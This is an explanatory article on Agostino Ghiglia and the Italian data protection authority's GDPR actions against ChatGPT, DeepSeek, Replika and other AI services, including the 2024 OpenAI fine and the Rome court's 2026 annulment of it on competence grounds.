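# Agostino Ghiglia on Italian privacy enforcement against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

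## Agostino Ghiglia and the authority he sits on

Agostino Ghiglia is a former right-wing politician from Turin who has sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), since July 2020. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal data. It restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined its maker, OpenAI, €15 million in December 2024, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

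Ghiglia became associated with these cases because he explained them to the international press. In *Exclusive-Italy watchdog to review other AI systems after ChatGPT brief ban*, a Reuters interview from May 2023, Pollina and Mukherjee quoted him on how the first case began: "We explored ChatGPT and realised it was not compliant with EU data privacy rules." He justified acting swiftly on the grounds that new AI laws were still years away. He also announced a wide review of generative AI tools available online.

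His other recorded remarks on AI are few and mostly short. Headlines in the archive of Key4biz, an Italian technology news site, show that he rejected mass surveillance by facial recognition in June 2021 and called for people to "humanise" technology in July 2022. In July 2024 he told the site that the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, regulates generative AI "thanks to us". That gives the Garante too much credit. EU governments had already put rules for general-purpose AI into their negotiating position in December 2022, before the ChatGPT order, although the European Parliament added its passages on generative AI a few months after the order.

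### From Turin politics to the Garante

Ghiglia has a law degree and worked as a journalist, but he made his name in elected office. 5G Italy's *Agostino Ghiglia*, a speaker's biography from a telecommunications conference, lists several terms as a city and regional councillor, with a Piedmont portfolio that took in innovation, research, energy and trade. In 2001 he won a seat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Parliament. The official results of the Camera dei deputati put him among the four deputies whom the Turin constituency elected by proportional representation, in the company of Fausto Bertinotti, then leader of Communist Refoundation, and Enrico Letta, a later prime minister. He served two legislatures in all and led his party's group on the committee for the environment and public works. (The English biography makes him the committee's "Parent Company", which must be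 a mistranslation of *capogruppo*, group leader.)

In *Report case, Schlein and Conte*, an article on the 2025 dispute over the board's political ties, Gagliardi identifies Ghiglia as a former member of National Alliance. That party grew out of the post-fascist Italian Social Movement, and many of its members, including Giorgia Meloni, later moved to Fratelli d'Italia.

According to the conference biography, Ghiglia held political posts until 2013. It also lists him as founding and directing firms in training, business consulting, IT and blockchain until the day of his election to the Garante. The biography lists no earlier post in data protection.

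Parliament elected Ghiglia on 14 July 2020, and his term began on 29 July. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*, board members serve seven years and cannot serve again, so his term ends in July 2027. He was still speaking publicly for the board in June 2026, when he told an accountants' forum that professional firms must map how data circulates, according to il Giornale's *Privacy, Ghiglia (GPDP): “Studi professionali devono mappare circolazione dei dati”* (2026). He was still a member in November, when Zazoom's *Garante della privacy si apre il caso sulla proposta di aumento* (2026), relaying the *Corriere della Sera*, reported that Rome prosecutors were investigating all four people elected in 2020.

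### How the board decides

Each house of Parliament elects two members of the Garante's board. In 2020 the Senate chose Ghiglia and Pasquale Stanzione, a former law professor, and the Chamber chose Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and Guido Scorza, according to IAPP's *Italian Parliament appoints Garante board members*. Under the consolidated text of Italy's Privacy Code, *Codice in materia di protezione dei dati personali* (2021), members of each house vote for only one candidate, which normally lets the opposition win one of the two seats. The Code also bars board members from outside professional work and elective office while they serve.

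The members choose a president from among themselves, and the president's vote breaks ties. Blitz Quotidiano's *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente* reported that they unanimously elected Stanzione president and Cerrina Feroni vice-president at their first meeting. The board has been one member short since January 2026, when Scorza announced his "irrevocable" resignation. On 2 July, Stanzione told Parliament that electing a fourth member was urgent, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reported.

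In an ordinary case, the Garante's staff investigate and then notify the company of the violations they suspect. The company can reply in writing and ask for a hearing. One board member, the rapporteur, then presents the case to the others. The board decides, and the rapporteur and the president sign the decision. A company that disagrees can challenge the decision in the ordinary courts.

In urgent cases, if the board cannot meet in time, the Garante's internal rules let the president adopt a measure alone. The board must ratify the measure at its next meeting, which has to take place within thirty days. If it does not, the measure loses its effect from the day it was adopted. Stanzione used this power for the first ChatGPT order, on 30 March 2023.

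When Ghiglia told Reuters that "we decided to act swiftly with ChatGPT", "we" referred to the institution. Only Stanzione signed the order of 30 March, and the rest of the board became involved afterwards. According to the records, another member, Cerrina Feroni, was the rapporteur for two later decisions, the fine on OpenAI and the order against DeepSeek.

The Garante's published decisions name the members present and the rapporteur, but do not give a vote count. Ghiglia's name among those present shows that he took part in the decision, but not that he voted for it, let alone that he wrote the reasoning or pushed for the case. His interviews are good evidence of his own views and of what a board member was willing to say in public about the authority's motives. The orders are better evidence than his interviews of why the board as a whole acted. The same caution applies to Stanzione's speeches,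 although as president he speaks for the authority when he presents its annual report to Parliament.

### A small staff, mostly lawyers

Ghiglia has been most consistent about the size of the office, a subject that has little to do with AI as such. In March 2021, he appealed to Parliament for more staff, under a Key4biz headline describing the authority as "at risk of collapse". Parliament was the right body to ask because the Garante, unlike Italy's other independent authorities, has no income apart from state funding, according to a *Corriere* report relayed by Zazoom.

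Two years later he told Pollina and Mukherjee that the authority had 144 staff, well below the numbers in France, Spain and Britain. Most had a legal background, and he wanted to hire three AI advisers with technical backgrounds. He also said that cases often start when board members "simply explore digital tools and applications" as these come out and notice possible breaches themselves.

Three advisers could not audit a large language model. But the Garante mostly asked AI companies questions that a lawyer can answer from a privacy notice, a sign-up page and the company's written replies, such as on what ground the company uses people's data, what it has told them and whether it checks its users' ages. A small office can also choose its targets. Reuters reported in a January 2025 profile that the Garante intervenes more often than similar bodies in many other EU countries, and listed a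 €27.8 million fine on Telecom Italia in 2020 and a 2021 order to TikTok to protect children better. Pollina and Mukherjee credited the Garante with the first ban on the companion chatbot Replika.

The authority's work has since expanded. Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026) lists companion-style AI, deepfakes and AI in schools among the year's new fields, in addition to telemarketing, workers' rights and health data.

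### What the GDPR lets the Garante do

The GDPR applies to personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public. It therefore covers both the conversations and account details of a chatbot company's users and the names, posts and biographies in the text the company used to train its model.

A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and Article 6 lists six. Consent, the best known, and performance of a contract with the person are of little help with training data, because a developer cannot practicably ask everyone whose name appears on the web and has no contract with most of them. Developers have tended to rely instead on "legitimate interest", which requires that the interest be lawful, that the developer really need the data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned not outweigh it. One of the main legal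 questions in the AI cases is whether training a commercial model passes this test.

Articles 13 and 14 also require a company to tell people who is using their data, for what purpose, on what legal basis, and what rights they have to object. Article 13 covers data the company collects directly from the person, such as a user's prompts, while Article 14 covers data from other sources and so applies even to people who have never used the chatbot. Article 14 makes an exception where informing each person would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then at least make the information public.

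When the Garante finds a breach, or suspects one too serious to wait, Article 58 lets it issue a range of orders. The headlines about a "ban" on ChatGPT and a "block" on DeepSeek referred to its power under Article 58(2)(f) to impose a temporary or definitive limitation of processing, up to a full prohibition. Such an order is addressed to the company and forbids it to use the personal data of people in Italy. It does not switch off a website or instruct internet providers to filter it. But a chatbot can hardly run without handling its users' data, so a company that obeys will usually have to withdraw the service. OpenAI did so itself in 2023, taking ChatGPT offline in Italy.

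Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. For breaches of the more technical duties, such as designing a service with privacy in mind or reporting a data leak, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For using data without a legal basis, failing to inform people or disobeying an order, it is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion faces up to €80 million under the upper ceiling. Within these limits, an authority has to weigh how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how far the company cooperated.

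### Which country's authority is in charge

Article 3(2) extends the GDPR to companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or monitor their behaviour there. There must be some sign that the company is aiming at the European market, so a website that a European merely happens to find is not enough.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop mechanism, a company that does have an EU establishment answers mainly to one lead authority in cross-border matters, that of the country where it has its main establishment. The mechanism is meant to spare companies 27 parallel investigations that could reach different results.

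Suppose a firm in Toronto with no EU office runs a homework chatbot used in every EU country. The GDPR applies to the firm through Article 3(2), but it has no lead authority. The Garante can investigate what happens to users in Italy, restrict the use of their data and fine the firm, and the Portuguese and Polish authorities can do the same in their own countries. If the firm then opens a subsidiary in Lisbon and puts it in charge of decisions about European users' data, the Portuguese authority becomes the lead. The Garante can still forward complaints, comment on the Portuguese draft decision and formally object to it. If the two cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. Acting alone, the Garante can do little more than adopt emergency measures for Italy that last up to three months.

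In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board took the view that a company's main establishment must make the decisions on why and how the company uses personal data, and have the power to carry them out. If the Lisbon office only sold subscriptions while Toronto still made those decisions, the one-stop-shop would not apply and the Garante would keep its full powers.

It is harder to decide which authority should judge what the firm did before March, and the question arose with OpenAI. The company had no EU establishment when Stanzione signed the first order in 2023, but by the time the Garante fined it, Ireland's data protection authority had become the lead authority.

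## ChatGPT: the 2023 ban, the 2024 fine and the 2026 annulment

### The leak and the order of 30 March

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial credit card details of some subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus. The fault lasted nine hours and affected 1.2% of the subscribers active in that time, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined OpenAI. Up to 440 of the affected subscribers were in Italy.

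OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. On 23 March it reported the leak to the Irish data protection authority, because it was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland. It assumed that the Irish authority would tell its European counterparts and did not notify the Garante, which learned of the leak from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative.

The investigation soon went beyond the leak. On 30 March Stanzione signed the urgent order limiting OpenAI's use of the personal data of people in Italy, on four grounds. OpenAI had not properly told users, or others whose data it had collected, how it used the data. It had no apparent legal basis for training its models on that data. Some of ChatGPT's output was false, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. And OpenAI intended the service for people over 13 but did not check ages, so children could receive answers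 unsuited to them.

### Nine conditions

OpenAI wrote on 3 April to offer a meeting, and two days later its executives spoke to the board by video. The company then promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. The board still ratified the order on 8 April, but met again on 11 April to set out how ChatGPT could return. Ghiglia was present and Stanzione was the rapporteur. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) would suspend the limitation once OpenAI met seven conditions, which were due by 30 April. Two more conditions had later deadlines.

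OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models, and link to it where new users would see it before signing up. It had to let people object to training on their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT. If ChatGPT produced false information about someone, OpenAI had to let that person have it corrected, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. Users had to state their age.

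The remaining condition required OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to choose either consent or legitimate interest instead. In Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, the authority reserved the right to examine that choice later.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met all seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks offline. The company had published a notice on training and a form that European users could use to object or ask for deletion. It had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on personal data. New users had to give their date of birth, and OpenAI turned away those under 13.

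This fell short in two respects of what the board had asked for. The order called for an age gate that would keep out all minors, but OpenAI let in teenagers who confirmed that a parent had agreed. OpenAI said it was still looking into correcting false output and that people could write to it in the meantime.

The eighth condition was a proper age verification system, for which OpenAI hired an outside company, Yoti. Users in Italy could scan an identity document, use a credit card or take a selfie from which software estimated their age. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the person had passed.

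The ninth condition required OpenAI to agree the content of an information campaign with the Garante and launch it on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online by 15 May. On that day *La Repubblica* carried an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the company bought space in two newspapers. It also put up a web page and proposed a joint video. Three days later the Garante objected that OpenAI had not consulted it. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on radio and television, but the Garante doubted that the plans would reach enough people and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. At a hearing the following year, OpenAI called the affair a misunderstanding.

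### Ghiglia's account of how the case began

Ghiglia told Pollina and Mukherjee that the case began when board members tried ChatGPT themselves. In the Garante's official account, it began with the press reports about the leak.

The two versions are compatible. The leak explains why the Garante opened a file in late March, when ChatGPT had been available for almost four months. Some of the grounds of the order had nothing to do with the leak. Anyone who signed up could see that OpenAI asked for no proof of age and that its privacy policy was only in English. But the Garante had to ask OpenAI in writing when it had chosen a legal basis for training.

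Ghiglia's other reason for acting swiftly was that AI laws were still years away. The order of 11 April does not mention this and rests on the GDPR alone. His remark is better evidence of motive, since it shows that at least one board member saw data protection law as a way to act on AI before Parliament or the EU had legislated.

The review of AI tools that Ghiglia announced was to lead to new investigations "if needed". The Garante has since pursued other AI companies on its own initiative. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. That report does not connect the case with Ghiglia's review.

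### The €15 million fine

The Garante sent OpenAI its formal charges on 26 January 2024 and heard the company in April. The board adopted decision 755 on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. All four members, including Ghiglia, attended the November meeting.

The board found five infringements. It gave each a date of completion, which later became important in court.

| Infringement | Complete on | Fine |
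|---|---|---|
| No proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis for training before launch | 30 November 2022 | €9 million for the first three together |
| Inadequate privacy notice | 30 November 2022 | |
| No age checks | 30 November 2022 | |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

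For the first infringement, the board decided that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training by 30 November 2022, when it launched ChatGPT. The board did not decide that OpenAI lacked a valid basis. OpenAI produced an impact assessment first drafted on 24 February 2023 and an undated analysis of its legitimate interest, which it later said dated from the same day.

OpenAI's main defence was that ChatGPT had started as a research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had discovered it and used it as a service. The board replied that the test is whether the company intended to offer a service, and that a free, easy-to-use tool available worldwide was offered to Europeans from the first day. The board seems right, because on OpenAI's reading a company's duties would begin at some uncertain point after launch, depending on how popular its product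 became.

The privacy notice was only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their data. It covered the data OpenAI collected from users but not its training on data from the web. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages, so people who had never used ChatGPT were the least informed. OpenAI argued that it had described its methods in research papers since 2019. The board thought an average user was very unlikely to have looked them up.

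The board held OpenAI to its own terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission. The company had no way to check that they did. The board dropped another charge about children's consent to the use of their data because OpenAI relied on a contract with its users, not consent.

The board treated the leak as minor, since OpenAI had reacted quickly and had at least told the Irish authority. It regarded the failed campaign as serious, because the campaign was one of the terms on which it had allowed ChatGPT back, and this failure accounted for 38% of the fine. That is still a striking share, given that OpenAI had attempted the campaign, however poorly, and that the three central infringements cost it €9 million in all.

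The total fine came to 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of about €948 million. The maximum, 4% of turnover, would have been roughly €38 million. The board gave weight to the size of the service, which had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and to the many other Italians whose details OpenAI might have collected from the web. It also gave OpenAI credit for the changes the company had made since. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within sixty days.

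The board also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month information campaign in the main Italian media explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data and how people can object. This time OpenAI had to submit its plan for approval first.

The Garante left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on people's data at all, and whether false statements about people breach the GDPR's accuracy principle, which had been one of the four grounds of the March 2023 order. It considered both matters still in progress when Ireland became the lead authority in February 2024, and so outside its own power to decide. Of the issues in the case, the answers to these two would matter most to other developers, since any company can write a better privacy notice.

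### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision in the Rome court on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision, including the campaign order. She ruled only on the first ground, that the Garante had lost the legal power (competence) to decide the case (judgment 4153/2026, Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

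OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had existed as a company since 24 March 2023, but the Irish authority did not recognise it as OpenAI's establishment for GDPR purposes until 15 February 2024. That was twenty days after the Garante sent its charges and more than eight months before the board imposed the fine.

The GDPR does not say what should happen to a case when a company acquires an EU establishment partway through. In a 2019 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that if a company sets up its main establishment in an EU country during a proceeding, the authority handling the case must transfer it to that country's authority. Under the opinion, a change after the final decision makes no difference. The judge acknowledged that the opinion was not binding but treated it as an authoritative guide. On this view, the Garante had lawfully opened its proceeding in January 2024 but should have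 transferred it to Ireland the following month.

The Garante had anticipated the objection, which is why decision 755 gave completion dates for the infringements. It argued that the duty to transfer applied only to infringements still in progress when the new establishment appeared, and that completed ones stayed with the authority that had been competent when the company committed them. It cited a paragraph of the opinion saying that the questions at issue concern "mainly" continuing infringements.

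The judge did not accept this. She reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only", and read the paragraph as an observation that long-running infringements are more likely to overlap with a change of establishment. She added that if competence depended on whether an infringement was complete, a court would have to examine the infringement before it knew which authority could rule on it. Two authorities could then end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. The Garante also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time governs an act, but she answered that only the facts had changed, not the law. Other European authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, which she took as confirmation.

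The court then had no need to consider the other nine grounds, so it never ruled on whether ChatGPT broke the GDPR or whether the €15 million fine was too high. The judge divided the costs between the parties because the questions were new.

### The dispute over the judgment

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, criticised the ruling in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They think the Garante was right that which authority can act should depend on whether the infringement is over. An authority becomes the lead authority because a company has an establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. The judge explained how Italy lost jurisdiction but not how Ireland could have gained it, so there may be no authority that can punish what OpenAI did at launch.

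The leak is the clearest example. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's deadline for reporting it passed before the company's Irish subsidiary existed.

Christakis and Monga also fear that others will copy the sequence. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If it got one recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would have to move, and the country that received them might have no power over earlier conduct elsewhere.

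The main argument for the ruling is that its test is clear. *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, describes the test as one of timing. The question is whether an authority had taken its final decision when the company gained its establishment. Whether an infringement is complete is much more open to argument, as decision 755 shows. The board treated the three launch infringements as complete on the day ChatGPT appeared when it dealt with competence, but as having lasted four months, until its own order ended them, when it set the fine. Both descriptions put the end well before February 2024, so the inconsistency did not affect the outcome, though it could in a closer case.

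The wording of the 2019 opinion also supports the judge's reading, since it refers to the transfer of "any" pending proceeding. But the Garante's reading had some support too. In *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026), Christakis mentions that a footnote in the May 2024 report of the European Data Protection Board's own ChatGPT task force also referred to transferring cases about infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". The judgment does not discuss that footnote.

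One of the judge's supporting arguments conflicts with her view that the Garante opened the proceeding lawfully. She cited two rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, in which the Garante's power to act depended on a company or a stable organisation in Italy. OpenAI had neither, but that was already true in January 2024, when by her own account the proceeding was lawfully opened.

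The launch may still face enforcement. Under the 2019 opinion, a transferred proceeding continues before the new lead authority, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements. But an opinion cannot give the Irish authority a power it lacks under the GDPR. Christakis and Monga consider the point unsettled and suggest that it may be a question for the EU's Court of Justice.

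The judgment is also only a first-instance ruling by a single judge. In March the Garante said it could not yet assess an appeal because it had not seen the reasoning. PPC Land reported in June that the ruling could still be appealed to the Court of Cassation when the reasoning came out at the end of May. No appeal appears to have been reported since.

### What the 2023 order changed

The annulment does not affect the orders of March and April 2023. OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment at the time, so the Garante was free to act even on the judge's reasoning. Those orders had also produced results long before the board agreed on a fine. Christakis, who had doubts about the size of the fine, wrote for the Cross-Border Data Forum that the ban led ChatGPT to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification within weeks, because "a regulator forced the issue".

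That is broadly fair, though the age verification took until the autumn and some of the work had begun earlier. OpenAI started to document its legal basis in January 2023 and revised its privacy policy on 14 March, before the leak. Users could already ask it not to train on their conversations, but people who did not use ChatGPT had no such option. OpenAI confirmed at its hearing that it introduced one for them after the Garante stepped in. That change is the best evidence that the order made a difference, and it concerns the largest group of people affected.

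Other changes were more limited. The Yoti checks applied only to users in Italy. In November 2023, OpenAI told the Garante that it could not always correct what its models had learned about a person. Where correction failed, OpenAI blocked the person's details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

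## Orders against DeepSeek, Replika and other AI services

### DeepSeek: three days in January 2025

The Garante blocked DeepSeek two days after first writing to it. The Chinese company had launched a free chatbot that month that within days overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store. In Italy, the consumer organisation Altroconsumo studied the service and its contract terms and then complained to the Garante, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, a law firm's analysis of the case.

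On 28 January 2025 the Garante wrote to Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek, the two companies that run the service. It asked what personal data they collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. It also asked what data they used to train their model and, if they had copied data from the web, how they informed the people concerned. The Garante gave them 20 days to answer, according to its press release *IA* (2025).

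On Wednesday the DeepSeek app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy. Stanzione said in ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025) that he did not know whether this "was down to us or not". He expected the case to proceed normally, with an in-depth investigation after the reply arrived.

In a reply dated the same day, the companies wrote that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the local stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the board ordered them to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. All four members attended, with Cerrina Feroni as rapporteur, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the text of order 33.

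### What Ghiglia said about the block

Ghiglia told Reuters that DeepSeek's reply had not reassured the authority and that the company had "worsened its position, which is why we decided to order the block". Reuters's first report, Rossi's *Italy's regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection*, did not include these remarks, but the Indian news site Madhyamam carried them in *Italy's watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek over privacy concerns*. Ghiglia added that DeepSeek had claimed it owed the Garante no further information, and that the company would stay banned in Italy unless it complied.

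This time "we" is accurate, because Ghiglia was in the room when the board adopted the order.

His explanation also fits the order's text, because the board treated the inadequate reply as a separate breach. But the board found most of the other breaches in DeepSeek's privacy policy, which it could have read before the companies replied. So the reply explains the timing of the block better than the grounds for it.

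### Why the GDPR applied

The board had no doubt that DeepSeek offered its service to people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied. A check on 30 January found that the app was no longer in either store and that the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. The website still opened in Italy. DeepSeek warned there of difficulties with new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could log in.

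That is a weak basis for the conclusion, because the order does not discuss whether DeepSeek was targeting Italians. The companies' letter contained better evidence, since they could only remove the app from Italian stores if it had been available there. The order mentions the removal but does not use it as evidence.

The board did reason this way less than three months later in the case of Replika, a companion chatbot. Replika's maker had told the Garante that it had cut off users in Italy, and the board took this as proof that the company had been serving them. This argument is awkward because a company that obeys an order helps to prove that the authority could issue it. Still, the board was very probably right that the GDPR applied to DeepSeek.

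### The breaches

The board found that DeepSeek had breached seven articles of the GDPR as well as its users' rights. The privacy policy was only in English and left out required information (Articles 12 to 14). It did not state precisely the legal basis for each use of data (Article 6). As with OpenAI, the board faulted the company's documentation and did not decide whether a valid basis could exist. People could not tell what DeepSeek did with their data, so they could not properly exercise their rights over it, such as asking for a copy or for deletion.

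DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU, which Article 27 requires of most non-European companies covered by the GDPR. It had also breached its duty to cooperate with the authority (Article 31) by not answering the main questions.

The remaining breach concerned security (Article 32). The board inferred it from the policy's statement that DeepSeek stores users' data in China. There may well be good reasons to worry about Chinese servers, but the order does not give any. It also does not discuss how the company protects the data or who can access it, and it does not cite the GDPR's separate chapter on transfers to other countries.

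D'Ottavio quotes one of the four board members as saying that data protection in China is "subordinated to state control". D'Ottavio does not name the member, so the remark cannot be attributed to Ghiglia.

### Why the board called the limitation "definitive"

The board called the limitation definitive, meaning that it has no end date, even though it was only just opening a full investigation. Stanzione's emergency orders against OpenAI and Replika were provisional. The limitation also needed no ratification, because the whole board adopted it. The board put off deciding on any further measures, such as a fine, until the investigation ended.

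The order contains no clause ending it once DeepSeek has fixed the problems, although D'Ottavio reads it that way and Ghiglia said much the same. The board had given OpenAI nine conditions for its return and the maker of Replika six, but it gave DeepSeek none. The companies behind DeepSeek could ask the board to lift the limitation or challenge it in court within sixty days. If they ignored it, they risked a criminal penalty under Italy's Privacy Code and a fine up to the GDPR's higher limit.

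### How far the block reached

The most visible change came before the order, when the companies removed the app from Italian stores the day after the Garante sent its questions. The questions therefore probably had more effect than the block. Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* noted that the app remained in the stores of other EU countries. In Italy, some people who had already downloaded the app could still use it, and the web version stayed available.

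Silicon UK also reported that the Garante had asked the government to block the app. The order contains no such request and is addressed only to the two companies.

Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante later wrote to AIIP, an association of internet providers, to point out that the service was unlawful. AIIP does not include the big providers TIM, WindTre and Fastweb. The Garante did not ask the providers to cut access, because no Italian law let it do so for a breach of privacy. AIIP was willing to talk but blocked nothing.

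In other fields, such as copyright and illegal betting, Italian law does oblige providers to block sites. The communications authority, Agcom, can have illegal football streams cut off in real time. The Garante hoped to work with Agcom, but Longo doubted this would be enough, because Agcom's powers under the EU's Digital Services Act do not expressly cover privacy. A new law would be a surer solution, and the Garante was reportedly considering an appeal to Parliament. The Garante told the newspaper that if it could not block an unlawful service, it could not enforce its measures.

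Even if DeepSeek's website were completely blocked, its models would still be available, because DeepSeek releases them openly for others to download and run on their own machines. If a hospital in Bologna ran one on its own servers to summarise patient records, the data would never reach DeepSeek. The order would not apply, because it covers only what the two companies do with data as part of the DeepSeek service. The hospital would still have to comply with the GDPR, including the strict rules on health data. The order would probably apply if the hospital used an app that sent the records to DeepSeek's servers, since it also covers the companies' "related services".

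In his March 2026 article for the Cross-Border Data Forum, Christakis described the ban as continuing and called it the most visible example of what data protection authorities can achieve, with DeepSeek "effectively excluded from the Italian market". Longo's account suggests that this overstates the practical effect, because the order, though still in force, had not closed the website when he wrote. The Garante does not appear to have announced a fine or any other outcome of its investigation since.

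### Replika

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, offers users a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, almost two months before the ChatGPT order, Stanzione signed an urgent order provisionally limiting Luka's use of data about people in Italy. Press reports had prompted the case, and the Garante had carried out preliminary checks.

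The Garante's main concern about Replika was the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. Replika was meant for adults but asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It did not block users who made clear in conversation that they were minors, and its replies could be sexually explicit. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that closed the case, recounts this history.

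Luka obeyed by blocking access from Italy in the app and on its website. In June 2023 the board suspended the limitation on six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users a new privacy notice, ask their age, stop rejected minors from trying again with another date of birth, and give users an easy way to exercise their rights. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate replies. Luka wrote in July that it had done all this.

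The staff sent Luka formal charges in February 2024, and the company did not reply or ask for a hearing. On 10 April 2025 the board found that, on the day of the first order, Luka had not identified the legal basis for each of its uses of data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had made no age checks. It fined the company €5 million, which the Garante announced in a press release on 19 May 2025. Scorza was the rapporteur. Ghiglia attended, but he seems not to have commented publicly on the case.

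The board's technicians also tested the new age checks and found flaws. A child who had lied about their age to get in could then change the date of birth in their profile to the real one and keep chatting. Users who failed the age check were supposed to wait 24 hours before trying again, but they could avoid the wait by opening a private browser window and entering a new email address, even one that did not exist. Replika asked users to confirm that they were adults only if they clearly said they were minors. The board gave Luka thirty days to fix these flaws and opened a separate investigation into how the company trains its model.

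Luka has challenged the decision in court. The Garante has omitted the passages on the fine from the published text because the case is pending.

The Rome court annulled the OpenAI fine because Ireland's authority had taken over as lead, which makes one of Luka's early arguments more relevant. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, where staff took part in decisions about personal data. If so, the Dutch authority would have been in charge. But Luka did not name the Dutch company or produce any document, and its terms of service mentioned only Delaware and San Francisco. The argument is unlikely to succeed unless Luka has better evidence for the court.

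### Deepfakes, workplaces and other chatbots

The Garante took several other measures on AI in 2025, which Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy* summarises from Stanzione's annual report. In October it provisionally limited the use of personal data by the company behind Clothoff, which makes fake nude images from photographs of real people. It also warned users of deepfake services that they might be breaking the GDPR, and urged providers to design their systems with privacy in mind.

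The Garante suspended a system that let passengers board by facial recognition at Milan's Linate airport, because the system kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 people in a central archive outside their control. It also warned Myndoor, an Italian start-up, that employers could not use its add-on for Teams and Slack to detect stress in workers by analysing their conversations.

The Garante took longer to decide the case against Character.AI, which it opened in November 2024 and decided on 3 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. It found that the operator had weak protections for minors, had assessed the risks to personal data too late and had been slow to appoint an EU representative, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

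In a test in April 2025, someone in Italy could register after giving an age of 15, although the company said it barred Europeans under 16. Mancino (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*, presents this as the weakness of relying on self-declared age, since a child can lie. But the user in the test declared an age below the limit, and the filter failed to reject it.

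The press accounts of these measures do not name a rapporteur or quote Ghiglia. The Linate measure comes closest to a subject he had taken up himself, facial recognition.

### Hasty or symbolic?

Critics can point to signs of haste in the DeepSeek order. The board had allowed 20 days for a reply but decided after two. It dated DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months ahead, which must be a slip. Other authorities started more cautiously. The Irish and South Korean authorities asked questions, and the Dutch authority warned the public and began an investigation. *Oops! It Did It Again*, by the consultancy Forrester, describes a "first-mover style that is becoming a staple" at the Garante.

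The other complaint is that the order was largely symbolic. Longo remarked that the word "blocks" in the Garante's January announcement sounded optimistic in hindsight.

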